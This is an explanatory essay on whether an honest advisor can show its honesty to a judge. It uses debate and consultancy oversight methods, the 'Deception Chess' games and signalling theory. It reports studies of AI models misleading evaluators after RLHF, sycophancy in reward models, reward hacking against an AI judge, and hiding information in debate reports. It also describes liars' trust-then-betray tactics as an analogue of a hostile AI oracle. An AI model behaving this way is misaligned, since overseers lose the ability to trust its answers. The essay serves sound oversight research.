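# Whether an honest advisor can show its honesty to a human judge during a dispute

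## A judge who cannot check everything and advisors who may lie

People often have to settle a question with help from others who know far more about it, as jurors do with expert witnesses and patients do with doctors. These advisors may disagree, and some may be lying. Philosophers have long asked how a layperson can sensibly choose between them. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, now ask the same about people who supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. A related question is what an honest advisor could say or do during a dispute to help the judge recognise it as honest.

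A patient has torn cartilage in her knee. A surgeon tells her to have an operation this month. Another doctor tells her that the operation does no better than exercise and that she should leave the knee alone. Each cites studies and says the other has misread the scan. The patient has a week to decide. She cannot read a scan, so she cannot tell whether the shadow on it is what the surgeon says it is. But she can find out whether the studies exist, whether the surgeon earns more if she has the operation, and whether either doctor contradicts something he said earlier.

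In Plato's *Charmides*, as Goldman recalls in *Experts* (2001), Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman formulated the modern version precisely and called it the "novice/2-expert problem". A novice hears two self-described experts contradict each other, and she has no opinions of her own in the field, or too little confidence in them to judge by them. Goldman calls statements outside the specialty exoteric, and she may be able to check these now or later. The rest are esoteric, such as claims about the shadow on the scan. Esoteric statements make up a large part of most expert arguments, so she can seldom settle the matter by following the arguments themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* sets out her two options: she can try to assess the issue anyway, or she can assess the people who testify. Goldman and his successors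 chose the second, since the first requires the novice to do what the experts trained to do.

Goldman is mainly concerned with competence, so a setting that includes liars needs further definition. The *judge* must make a decision and wants to get it right, but she has limited time and cannot check every claim. An *advisor* knows more than the judge and tries to influence her decision. An *honest advisor* says what it believes and does not try to mislead; a *dishonest advisor* tries to bring the judge to a wrong decision or a false belief. Each advisor knows whether it is honest, but the judge does not. She may not even know how many of each kind she faces, since two honest doctors can disagree about a knee, and so can two liars selling different treatments. Two experimental chess games used a small version of this arrangement, in which a player took advice from one honest advisor and two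 liars. Both kinds of advisor want the judge to believe them, so a dishonest advisor has a motive to copy whatever an honest one does to earn belief. The theory of signals concerns the conditions under which the dishonest advisor does not benefit from copying.

### Honesty, reliability and credibility

*Reliability* is how often an advisor's claims are correct, whatever its intentions. *Credibility* is how much the judge believes an advisor, rightly or wrongly. An advisor can have any one of honesty, reliability and credibility without the other two, though people often use "trustworthy" to mean all three.

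An advisor's record of accuracy doesn't show whether he is honest. A surgeon whose teachers wrongly told him that a knee operation works can sincerely recommend it for his whole career. A dishonest advisor can give good advice for years. Suppose a doctor takes money from a maker of knee implants and lies only when an implant is in question, which happens on one visit in twenty. If his other advice is sound, he is right 95 percent of the time, while a colleague who never lies but reads scans less well might be right 85 percent of the time. A patient who knew both records exactly would rank the liar higher, and that ranking would serve her well except when an implant is in question.

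An advisor can seem credible without having either. Goldman distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one, and he warns that quick, smooth answers may reflect coaching rather than mastery. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated debates about detective stories in which one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote the speeches of one side, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one, using devices such as jargon, padding and logical fallacies. The facts of each story stayed the same. Each of 369 people judged a single debate, and on average the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side. The estimate is imprecise (the 95 percent interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2), and the team had kept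 only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges beforehand, so the figure describes rhetoric selected for its effect.

### Why AI raises the question

People increasingly judge work by AI systems that know more about the subject than they do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) warns that if systems match or exceed human ability across a wide range of tasks, people may no longer be able to judge their actions efficiently. Poor judgements then affect the systems themselves, because developers use the judgements for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers fit a second model (the reward model) to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that score well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues,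 2023) points out that if people cannot tell true answers from false ones, this procedure will train a model to sound truthful without necessarily making it truthful.

It is harder to say how far this happens in practice, and one prominent experiment on it has serious problems. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that RLHF left a model no better at answering questions about long stories but much better at convincing people. Evaluators with three minutes per question accepted its wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often than before the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and found that the training runs had cut the stories so short that some 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer held enough information to determine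 the answer. The reward model was never given the story. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it can only improve by sounding right. When they restored the full stories in one of the set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

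Reward models' preferences provide better evidence. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but the agreeing responses scored higher for roughly 30 to 40 percent. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set of candidates produced more agreement with the mistake.

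A model can drift this way without trying to mislead anyone, so it may not count as a dishonest advisor under the definition above. The judge still faces much the same problem, because training has favoured the features that made her inclined to believe the model.

### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using disagreement between AI systems to help a human judge. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, and training rewards winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport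 takes only two weeks. Each reply raises something the judge had not thought of, and the debate continues until it reaches a point she can settle correctly. The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues left experiments to determine whether this holds in any particular setting. If it holds, a debater that lies should expect its opponent to expose it, and training should push both toward honesty.

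OpenAI's announcement, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compared the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury and acknowledged that people might be poor judges. In the original game, neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Many later experiments assign the sides instead, so one debater must argue for an answer the researchers know to be wrong. *Debate* in this sense is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the better one, though in some experiments the debaters are people.

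*Consultancy* takes the opponent away. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a comparison: a single advisor argues for one of two answers, with an even chance that it is the wrong one, and responds to the judge's questions. In their experiments the advisors had read a story that the judge had not, and could show her short verified quotations from it. The judge chose when to stop and then gave a probability to each answer. Her score was

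$$\log_2(p) - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability she gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times she had asked to continue. Leaving the extra rounds aside, a judge who stays at 50 percent scores −1; one who goes to 90 percent scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong. Under this rule she does best on average by reporting what she really believes. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer, with no term for whether the answer was true. The judge, in other words, scored for being right and the debaters for being believed.

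Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person faces one unreliable expert with nobody there to object. Human judges have tended to do better with debate, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, again found an improvement after debates and none after consultancies. However, the usual comparison depends on having the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains in its summary of earlier results. A judge who believed every such consultant would be right only half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) drops this condition, so its consultancy has no critic but does not force the advisor to argue for something false.

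### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Debate works" could mean that the judge can tell who is honest, that the judge can reach the right decision, or that honesty is the winning strategy for an advisor in training. These are separate claims, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for another.

A judge can decide correctly without forming an opinion about who is honest. Irving and colleagues describe a debate over how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the other debater points to that half. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests herself. She learns which debater was wrong without having to judge whether either was sincere. A judge can also identify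 the honest advisor and still decide wrongly. If the patient correctly picks out the surgeon as honest, but the surgeon is mistaken, she has an operation she did not need.

A right decision also doesn't show that the winning advisor was honest. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of debate in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the other may challenge any that look inaccurate. The rules have to tolerate small errors, so a debater can tilt its reports slightly in a chosen direction and still win. It can use the tilt to convey something about an unrelated matter, and the amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The result is about a formal protocol with no human judges, but a human advisor could do something similar. The second doctor could rightly talk the patient out of surgery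 with true stories of surgical mishaps, but take them all from the hospital that competes with his clinic, and so also turn the patient against that hospital.

Whether training favors honesty depends on what the judge's verdicts reward over many disputes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding whether each solution was right. When the model played alone, the AI judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, which means the model was learning to get wrong solutions past the judge. They then had the same model also play a critic, rewarded for persuading the AI judge that the solution was wrong. With the critic, the AI judge stayed accurate for much longer, and correct answers peaked at about 75 percent, compared with 73 percent without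 it. This gives the 2018 premise some indirect support, since the experiment measured correct answers and not honesty. What won in training also depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the AI judge tended to favor.

Even if honest players win the debate game, training on it may not produce an honest advisor. Buhl and colleagues sketch what a full safety argument from debate would need. They separate the claims that a system has become good at the game, that good play implies it is mostly honest, and that it will stay so once in use. They also have to assume that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. A bias like the one Liu and colleagues measured, repeated across a training run, would train debaters to use rhetoric. All this gives little help to the patient with a week to decide, because she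 meets her advisors after their training, cannot see what they were rewarded for, and has to go by what they say and do in front of her.

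## Two chess games with one honest advisor and two liars

Chess is convenient for studying a judge in the patient's position. A weak player cannot see most of what a strong player sees on the board, so he has to choose between advisors much as the patient does. But after the game, anyone can use a chess engine (a program that plays far better than any human) to check which advice was good.

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed an experiment of this kind in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*. They use "oracle" to mean an AI system that can act on the world only by exchanging messages. A player would get advice from one chess oracle, much stronger than himself, and chance would decide whether its goal was for him to win or to lose. He would know the odds, which would be set so that always ignoring the oracle was better than always following it. The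 experiment would test whether he could do better than by ignoring it. To see whether the advice changed his choice, the experimenters could have him pick a move before hearing it, then let him keep that move or switch to one the oracle proposed. In a variant, he would get advice from both kinds of oracle at once without knowing which was which, and most of it would come from the hostile ones.

Miller and colleagues expected both kinds of oracle to find the job hard. A hostile oracle that suggests plainly bad moves reveals that it is hostile, so it has to steer the game toward positions where a losing move looks good. It can suggest strong moves to gain trust, but the player may then reach a position he can win without help. A friendly oracle struggles because the best move sometimes looks bizarre to a human, and because a hostile oracle can repeat any reassurance the friendly one gives.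 The paper proposed the experiment but did not run it. Three years later, a few volunteers played a close version of it, with people as the advisors.

### How the games worked

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, suggested on Facebook a test of whether people could get AI systems they don't trust to help them make AI safe. A chess player would get advice from three experts, two of them lying, to see whether he played better. Zane, a user of the web forum LessWrong, designed an experiment based on this idea and asked for volunteers that October. The opponent was to be stronger than the player but weaker than the advisors, so the player would probably lose on his own and probably win if he always followed the honest advisor. Zane adopted a reader's suggestion to use a computer program as the opponent, because its strength stays fixed.

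The advisors could give reasons and argue with each other. Each knew his own role, and since there were exactly two liars, the honest advisor could work out that both of the others were lying. The liars could not identify each other this way, and at the end of the first game one of them was still only 90 percent sure which of the other two was honest. Zane wanted to keep chess engines away from the advisors, and also ruled out test games in which two advisors play out a disputed position to see who wins. Zane argued that people who must decide whether to trust a plan for a powerful AI system cannot first try it out on another planet. One reader objected that the second rule has no clear boundary, since an argument like "if you go there, I take your knight" is already part of a game.

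Zane reported the first game in *Deception Chess* (2023), with rough ratings for everyone involved. Chess ratings predict results from the gap between two players. By the usual formula, a player rated $d$ points below his opponent can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Zane put Alex, the judge, at 800–900 on the US Chess Federation's scale and the advisors at 1500–1600. The opponent was Komodo 12, a program on the website Chess.com with an official rating of 1600, which Zane thought inflated and marked down to 1200–1300. On those figures Alex alone would have scored somewhere between 5 and 15 percent against it, and an advisor playing for himself between 76 and 91 percent.

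They played in one sitting with a limit of three hours and used about two and a half. Komodo moved within seconds, so they spent nearly all of that time on discussion. Alex and the advisors talked in a group chat on Discord, where Alex posted a screenshot after each move.

### Game 1, a win

Zane was the honest advisor, and two other forum users, Aphyer and Adam, were the liars. The liars gave good advice at first, because they knew the opening better than Zane did and neither wanted to give himself away immediately. Adam later suspected that he had given himself away on move 7 by suggesting a bishop move that the group thought too risky, though engine analysis showed it was about as good as the move Alex played. Adam did more harm on move 17, when he proposed the pawn advance that became Alex's first big mistake. Hardly anyone objected, and Zane, who had considered two replies, missed the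 one that Komodo chose.

On move 21 they argued about where to put Alex's queen. Zane wanted it on an active square in the centre. Aphyer privately agreed, but tried to talk Alex out of it. He said that the queen might get trapped there and that Zane was probably plotting to help the other side. Alex trusted him and chose a quieter square, although he remembered most of the advisors favouring the active one. Aphyer had made up the danger, but engine analysis after the game showed that Komodo really could have trapped the queen. He reckoned that his biggest contribution was saving Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game.

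The honest advisor sincerely recommended a bad move, and the liar argued against it with a true claim that he believed was false. If Alex had been able to check the claim immediately, the result would have counted in the liar's favour.

Komodo then gave away a pawn for nothing on move 28 and made another simple mistake on the next move. Zane recommended a good pawn sacrifice, but Alex declined it because it looked suspicious and he was winning easily anyway. Zane later wondered whether it had been wise to suggest it. Adam had spent part of the game defending a king move that everyone else thought terrible, because he saw no way to abandon it without looking dishonest. He now confessed and resigned. Aphyer told Zane privately that he was ready to resign too, and the game ended there.

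Alex was then 70 percent confident that Aphyer was the honest advisor. Adam had already confessed, so this left 30 percent for Zane, who was the honest one. On the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used for their judges, Alex would have received about −1.7, worse than the −1 for an even guess.

Alex said he won by concentrating on judging the moves, and that he did not try to test the advisors. For each suggestion, he asked whether it would leave him better off than the alternatives, which he found much easier than thinking of a good move himself. He avoided positions that looked risky, however strongly the advisors recommended them. He believed he had played only moves that at least one advisor recommended, and he counted it as a strong sign when all three agreed.

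That last habit is sound even if Alex can't tell who is lying, because one of the three advisors is honest and a move that all three recommend must have his support. The liars can prevent agreement on a good move only by objecting to it, which may make them less trusted. Unanimity doesn't help when the honest advisor is mistaken, and the pawn advance on move 17 went through with little opposition from anyone. Alex's caution also led him to turn down a good sacrifice along with the bad risks.

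Aphyer gave Alex less credit for the result. He had planned to stay almost entirely honest, build up trust and betray Alex late in the game. Alex did come to trust him. At one point the other two advisors recommended one move, Aphyer mentioned that he might prefer another, and Alex played Aphyer's without asking the other two about it. But Aphyer had overestimated Komodo, and the game was nearly over by the time he was ready to betray Alex. He thought he could quite likely have ruined Alex's position if Komodo had held out for another 15 moves. Miller and colleagues had described this risk for a hostile oracle that gives too much good advice.

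They also set out a small game that shows when such a plan works. A player may open two of many doors, one after the other, and before each choice an oracle that knows what is behind them names a door. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A hostile oracle will never name the door with the great prize, because the trust it gained could not make the player lose as much on the second door. As long as friendly oracles are not too rare, the player should follow the first tip, and if he finds the great prize he can trust the second. In a second version of the game, one door hides a trap that goes off only if the player opens that door second, and it does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle will now lead him to the great prize first, so he learns nothing about the oracle by finding it. Chess is usually closer to the second version,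 since one blunder can undo thirty good moves.

### Game 2, a loss

The second judge, Max, was new to chess. His three advisors were rated about 1900 on Chess.com, and his opponent was Komodo 10, officially rated 1400 but again probably weaker. Conor was the honest advisor, and Blake and Henri were the liars. The time limit was again three hours.

Some of Max's trouble came from not being used to chess notation rather than from the advisors' lies. Chess players write a move as a letter for the piece and a coordinate for the square. On move 2 he brought out a bishop though the advisors were suggesting other moves, probably because he had misunderstood them. On move 15 they told him to advance the pawn at the edge of the board, and he advanced the one beside it. Conor and Zane, who was there to clarify the rules, explained some of the notation during the opening. Readers later argued about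 whether the honest advisor should have asked for a pause to explain it properly.

The gap in skill also meant that the advisors could hardly discuss anything more than one or two moves ahead with Max, so they fell back on general strategic ideas. Zane thought this hurt Conor most, because Conor found it harder than the liars did to justify his suggestions this way. That seems plausible, since a strong player can find a respectable principle to support almost any move. On move 17 Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens, but Max followed Blake and Henri and moved a knight. He did listen to Conor at other times, including on moves 14 and 18.

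By move 22 Komodo had made mistakes of its own and Max had a winning position. His knight could capture a rook in the corner, and Blake told him to take it. Conor insisted that this would be a horrible blunder. Max took the rook immediately, and Komodo's queen captured his own, which stood undefended on the next square. He could have captured Komodo's queen first and still won the rook a move later. Komodo checkmated him on move 34.

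This dispute was easier to judge than the one over Alex's queen. Both queens were in plain view, and a single move proved Conor right. A beginner who stopped to look could have checked it without deciding whom to trust. Zane blamed the loss mainly on lack of time, saying that Max often decided quickly for fear of running out and that Blake took advantage of this. But the whole game took only a little over two of the three hours. Max probably had time to examine that capture, and his fear of running out of time may have hurt him more than the time limit did.

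After the game, Max said he was sure that Blake had been lying, but it is not clear when he became sure. If it was before move 22, he lost his queen on the advice of someone he thought was a liar. If losing the queen convinced him, he found out too late for it to help. He also had not realised that there were two liars. Once Zane told him, he correctly named Henri as the other one with 90 percent confidence. This misunderstanding could easily have hurt him during play, since a judge who expects one liar and thinks he has found him will assume the other two advisors are honest.

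### What the games can support

In game 1, Alex won while trusting the wrong advisor, which shows that a judge can decide well without identifying the honest one. In game 2, Max lost, although he could name both liars afterwards. This game is weaker evidence because nobody knows what Max believed on move 22, but it suggests that suspecting a liar is of little use to a judge who cannot compare the alternatives or does not take the time to.

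The games don't show why one judge won and the other lost. Max was a weaker player than Alex and had different advisors and a different opponent. Even if the two games had been identical trials, one win in two would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent.

The games also had no control condition. Before the first game, a reader had suggested that the judge also play with three honest advisors, who might confuse him too if they had different plans in mind. Nobody ran that comparison or had Alex play a series of games against Komodo 12 without help, so his win could be due in good part to the program's blunders. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* (2024) reports a more controlled experiment on the effect of chess advice. Players at chess tournaments evaluated positions from past games and could revise their evaluations after advice from a stronger or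 a weaker player. The experiment varied the advisor's skill but did not test the effect of lying.

Zane was also wary of applying the first result to AI. The advisors were only several hundred rating points above Alex, and the effect might vanish if a beginner were judging a world champion's advice. A highly capable liar would be unlikely to rescue the judge by accident, as Aphyer did. It might also need only one chance to deceive him, and would get more than one or two.

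Zane never organised a third game. The nearest thing to a follow-up was Richard Willis's *AI debate* (2023), a LessWrong post that presented two chess positions and invited readers to choose a move after reading advice from two imaginary AI advisors, both written by Willis. Using single positions saves time, because a liar may need to lie on only a few moves in a whole game.

In Willis's first position, the advisors had already finished their debate. One reader, who put himself at about 1450 on Chess.com, first sided with the advisor who had the better move. Then she gave a long sequence of moves that he could not verify and left out a reply that seemed obvious to him. He concluded that she was deceiving him and switched to the other advisor. The engine later showed that the missing reply was the best one, so she had lost his trust partly through a real oversight. Willis admitted that the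 two moves were close in strength, which made this a hard case.

The second position had a clearer answer, and readers could question both advisors. The same reader asked several questions and bluffed that he trusted neither advisor and would play a move of his own. He ended up 75 percent confident in the deceptive advisor and chose its move. The honest advisor's move would have left him ahead by the equivalent of two pawns, but the move he chose left him behind by the same amount. He had never asked the honest advisor about the reply that refuted that move, and he said afterwards that he had been far too confident. Another reader, rated about 1400, leaned toward the better advisor in both positions because the other one kept ignoring the opponent's options. The exercise had few readers, and one man wrote all the advisors' parts, so it is better evidence of how a judge can go wrong than of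 how often that happens.

No one seems to have repeated the full games since, with people or with language models. One reader of Zane's report suggested that models could now take all five parts if they had chess engines of different strengths. Some models already play decently without an engine. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 solved between 68 and 100 percent of the chess puzzles in each of fourteen categories. An ordinary engine would help the honest advisor more than the liars, because it is built to find good moves. The liars need bad moves that look good, and Miller and colleagues noted that how a move looks depends on how people see the board.

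## When a sign of honesty is evidence of honesty

During the second chess game, Conor could have asked for a pause to explain the notation to Max. Max might have taken the request as a sign that Conor wanted him to understand the moves. He might also have thought that a liar could ask for a pause. Both thoughts are reasonable, but how far the request should have changed his mind depends on how often honest advisors make such a request compared with liars.

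A *signal* is an observable act from which a judge may infer whether an advisor is honest. Let $\pi$ be the share of honest advisors that the judge expects before she sees the act, $h$ the share of honest advisors who perform it, and $m$ the share of dishonest advisors who do. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, then gives

$$P(\text{honest} \mid \text{act}) = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi)\,m}.$$

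The top line counts the honest advisors who perform the act, and the bottom line counts all the advisors who do. Suppose there are 300 advisors and one in three is honest, as in the chess games. If 60 percent of the honest advisors ask for a pause, they make 60 requests. If liars ask equally often, they add 120 requests, so 60 out of 180 come from honest advisors and the judge's estimate that the advisor is honest stays at 33 percent. If 30 percent of the liars ask, the share is 60 out of 120, and her estimate rises to 50 percent. If only 6 percent of them ask, the share is 60 out of 72, and her estimate rises to about 83 percent.

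| Honest advisors expected | Liars who ask | Chance of honesty after a request | Chance of honesty without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 in 3 | 30% | 50% | 22% |
| 1 in 3 | 6% | 83% | 18% |
| 99 in 100 | 30% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

These percentages are invented, but in general what matters is the ratio of $h$ to $m$. Milgrom (1981) proved in *Good News and Bad News* that one observation is better news than another for every judge who has any doubt if and only if its ratio is higher. An act with a ratio of 1 should not change any judge's belief.

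The second and fourth rows have the same ratio, so the request doubles the odds of honesty in both. This brings a judge who expected two liars in three to even odds, but it barely changes the confidence of a judge who expected one liar in a hundred and was already nearly certain of the advisor's honesty. The judge's estimate of how many liars there are therefore matters more than the request. A judge who wrongly expects one liar among three advisors, as Max may have done, would be 80 percent confident after the same request when he should be 50 percent confident.

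She can do a little better by comparing the advisors if she knows that exactly one of the three is honest and they act independently. If only one asks for a pause, the chance that he is honest rises from 50 to 64 percent. If all three ask, each advisor's chance of being honest falls back to 33 percent.

### The mimicry argument

*Mimicry* is a dishonest advisor's copying of the acts by which a judge would recognise an honest one. When honest and dishonest advisors behave alike, economists speak of *pooling*; when they behave differently enough for the judge to tell them apart, of *separation*. A sceptic can argue that every dispute with capable liars ends in pooling:

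1. The judge sees only what the advisors do, never what they intend.
2. A capable liar can do anything that an honest advisor can do.
3. A liar gains from being believed.
4. So liars will copy whatever honest advisors do, and no behaviour separates the two.

The first premise is nearly right. The judge can't see intentions, but she can see some things that an advisor can't change. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) calls features a person can alter "signals" and those a person can't alter "indices". A person's past record is an index because it can no longer be changed. For example, the patient with the torn cartilage can find out who paid the surgeon last year, whatever he tells her now.

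The second premise holds for words and manner, and it holds better the more capable the liar is. It fails for acts that succeed only if certain facts are true. On move 22 of Max's game, Conor could have pointed at the undefended queen. Blake could have said that something defended it, but he could not have pointed to a defender, because there was none. A liar also can't do harm while copying everything an honest advisor does, because he would have to give the same recommendations. He has to depart from them at some point to do harm, but this doesn't help a judge who can't recognise the departure.

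The third premise is true but too weak to support the conclusion. A liar gains from being believed, but he will copy an honest advisor only if that gain outweighs the drawbacks of copying, including the risk of exposure. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) models this trade-off. In one example, a teenager buys alcohol with a fake driving licence. The shop can wave customers through or make the effort to check them, and a check catches only some of the fakes. If hardly anyone used a fake, shops would stop checking because it wouldn't be worth the effort, and more teenagers would be tempted to try. Once many did, shops would check more, which would deter them.

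For a wide range of conditions, this pushing and pulling settles at a point where the shop checks some customers and not others. The share of mimics among the people who show a licence is then

$$\frac{d}{\ell\,(1-p)},$$

where $d$ is the cost of a check, $\ell$ is the loss from missing a mimic, and $p$ is the chance that a mimic survives a check. Suppose a check costs a judge one hour, trusting a liar costs her twenty, and checks catch half the liars. The share is $1/(20 \times 0.5)$, or 10 percent. In Fearon's model the genuine people always show the sign, so an advisor who shows it is honest with a probability of 90 percent, even if two advisors in three are liars. Only one liar in eighteen bothers to copy it.

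In the formula, the share of mimics doesn't depend on how badly the liars want to be believed, because the judge checks more often when they want it more. The share falls when the judge has more to lose. Fearon suggests that this may help explain why few people seem to try to pass as members of another group during a genocide, when the stakes are extremely high.

The result changes outside that middle range. If the burden of checking outweighs the benefit, the judge never checks, and every liar who finds copying the sign worth the effort goes undetected. If checks are unreliable and liars have little to lose from exposure, many will copy the sign even when they are certain to be checked, and the share of mimics rises. In the model, a check also never mistakes an honest person for a mimic, but a reader of Willis's chess positions mistook an advisor's oversight for deception. The balance also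 depends on both sides adjusting to each other over many encounters, whereas Max had only one game and the patient is making a decision about one knee.

So the mimicry argument fails as a general proof. It still holds when a dishonest advisor can copy signs of honesty without effort or penalty and the judge has nothing to check.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists use *cheap talk* for statements that carry no direct penalty or reward and that the listener cannot check. "I am the honest one" is an example, since honest and dishonest advisors will both say it. But cheap talk can carry some information if the advisor wants roughly what the judge wants. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an advisor who knows some quantity and a listener who acts on what he tells her. They found that he in effect reports only a range containing the quantity, and that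 the most he can convey increases as the two parties' preferences get closer.

A small example shows why a patient can't rely on precise figures from a surgeon who wants more treatment than she does. Suppose the right amount of treatment for a knee is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The patient wants exactly that amount, and the surgeon wants 0.1 more. For each of them, the loss from missing the preferred amount is proportional to the square of the miss. If the patient took the surgeon's figures literally, he would add 0.1 to each. If she learned to subtract 0.1, he would add 0.2.

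The surgeon can still communicate truthfully with two words. Suppose "mild" means anything below 0.3 and "severe" means anything above it. The patient chooses the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "mild" and 0.65 for "severe". If the knee is exactly 0.3, the surgeon wants her to choose 0.4, which is halfway between those two choices, so he has no reason to prefer either word. He prefers "mild" for any milder knee and "severe" for any worse one, so he uses both words truthfully, although he would distort a number. With a bias of 0.1, he can use at most two words this way. With a bias of 0.01 he can use up to seven, and with a bias of 0.25 or more she learns nothing from his words. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such arrangements exist and gave a correct proof of the same theorem.

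People are somewhat more truthful than they would be if they only pursued their own advantage. In the laboratory experiments of *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders conveyed less information as their interests diverged from the receivers', as the theory predicts, but they consistently revealed more of the truth than it predicts.

The theory leaves out advisors who say what they believe whatever the incentives, and such advisors give cheap talk some value even when others are trying to deceive. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and every advisor knows the right one. If 99 in 100 advisors are honest, the judge should follow the advice. If only one in three is honest and the liars always name the wrong answer, she should choose the opposite of whatever she hears, and she'll be right two times in three. Liars who foresee this will tell the truth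 a quarter of the time, which makes an advisor's answer right exactly half the time, so the judge learns nothing from it. A liar may therefore have reason to tell the truth quite often even if, unlike Aphyer, he isn't building trust for a later betrayal.

### Signals that cost a liar more

Spence asked how an employer could learn which applicants are productive when all of them would claim to be. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but $y$ units of it cost the first group $y$ and the second group $y/2$. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ units and a wage of 1 to everyone else.

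Reaching $y^*$ therefore earns either kind of worker one extra unit of pay. The less productive workers stay away if $y^*$ is more than 1. The more productive ones pay the price if $y^*/2$ is less than 1. Any requirement in the range

$$1 < y^* < 2$$

separates the groups perfectly, and the employer finds his expectation confirmed each time he hires. For advisors, the equivalent condition is

$$c_D > g_D \quad \text{and} \quad c_H < g_H,$$

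where $c_D$ and $c_H$ are what the signal costs a dishonest and an honest advisor, and $g_D$ and $g_H$ are what each gains if the judge believes it. The cost must exceed the liar's gain but not the honest advisor's.

A sign of honesty is evidence only if it is harder for a dishonest advisor to produce. A ten-minute pause takes everyone the same time, and a language model can write twenty careful pages as easily for a false answer as for a true one. Spence shows that when a qualification costs all workers the same, they may still all acquire it, because employers come to expect it and pay less to anyone without it. Employers then learn nothing from it about any applicant. Even a difference in cost may not be enough if the signal comes only in certain amounts. If workers could buy only one or three units of education, one unit would not deter the less productive workers, and three would cost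 the more productive workers more than they gained.

Honesty doesn't obviously make any signal easier to send, the way ability makes school easier. One way to create a difference in cost is to make the advisor pay if things turn out badly. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the examples of a doctor who guarantees that a patient's illness won't return and a lawyer who charges $1,000 if the case is lost and $10,000 if it is won. The client can't judge the lawyer's skill, but both will know who won. A seller with a bad product expects to pay out more often, so the same promise costs him more.

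Suppose an advisor puts up a sum of money and forfeits it if his claim proves false. A liar is caught half the time, an honest advisor turns out to be mistaken 5 percent of the time, and either would gain 100 dollars from being believed. The liar loses half the sum on average, so any sum above 200 dollars deters him. The honest advisor loses only 5 percent of it on average, so he will put up as much as 2,000 dollars. If the judge requires a sum between 200 and 2,000 dollars, only an honest advisor can expect to gain by putting it up.

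If the liar has more at stake than the honest advisor, there may be no sum that deters the liar without also driving the honest advisor away. Suppose the liar gains 1,000 dollars from being believed and the honest advisor gains only 20. The judge then needs a sum above 2,000 dollars to deter the liar, but the honest advisor withdraws at 400. This may be the usual situation when somebody has taken the trouble to corrupt an advisor. A doctor paid by an implant maker may earn far more from one operation than an honest colleague earns from talking a patient out of it. The sum needed to deter the liar is larger still if false claims rarely come to light, or do so only years later.

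Even a signal that works burdens the honest people who send it. In Spence's example, raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 makes productive workers pay more without improving the sorting. If the two groups are equally large and there is no signal, everyone earns 1.5. With the signal, unproductive workers earn 1 and productive workers keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education, so both groups are worse off. A judge who can choose how demanding a signal is should therefore make it just demanding enough to deter liars.

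### Evidence the judge can check

Checkable evidence works differently because the liar cannot make the statement, or at least cannot make it without being exposed immediately. He can still keep quiet, but Grossman argues that under the right conditions this won't help him.

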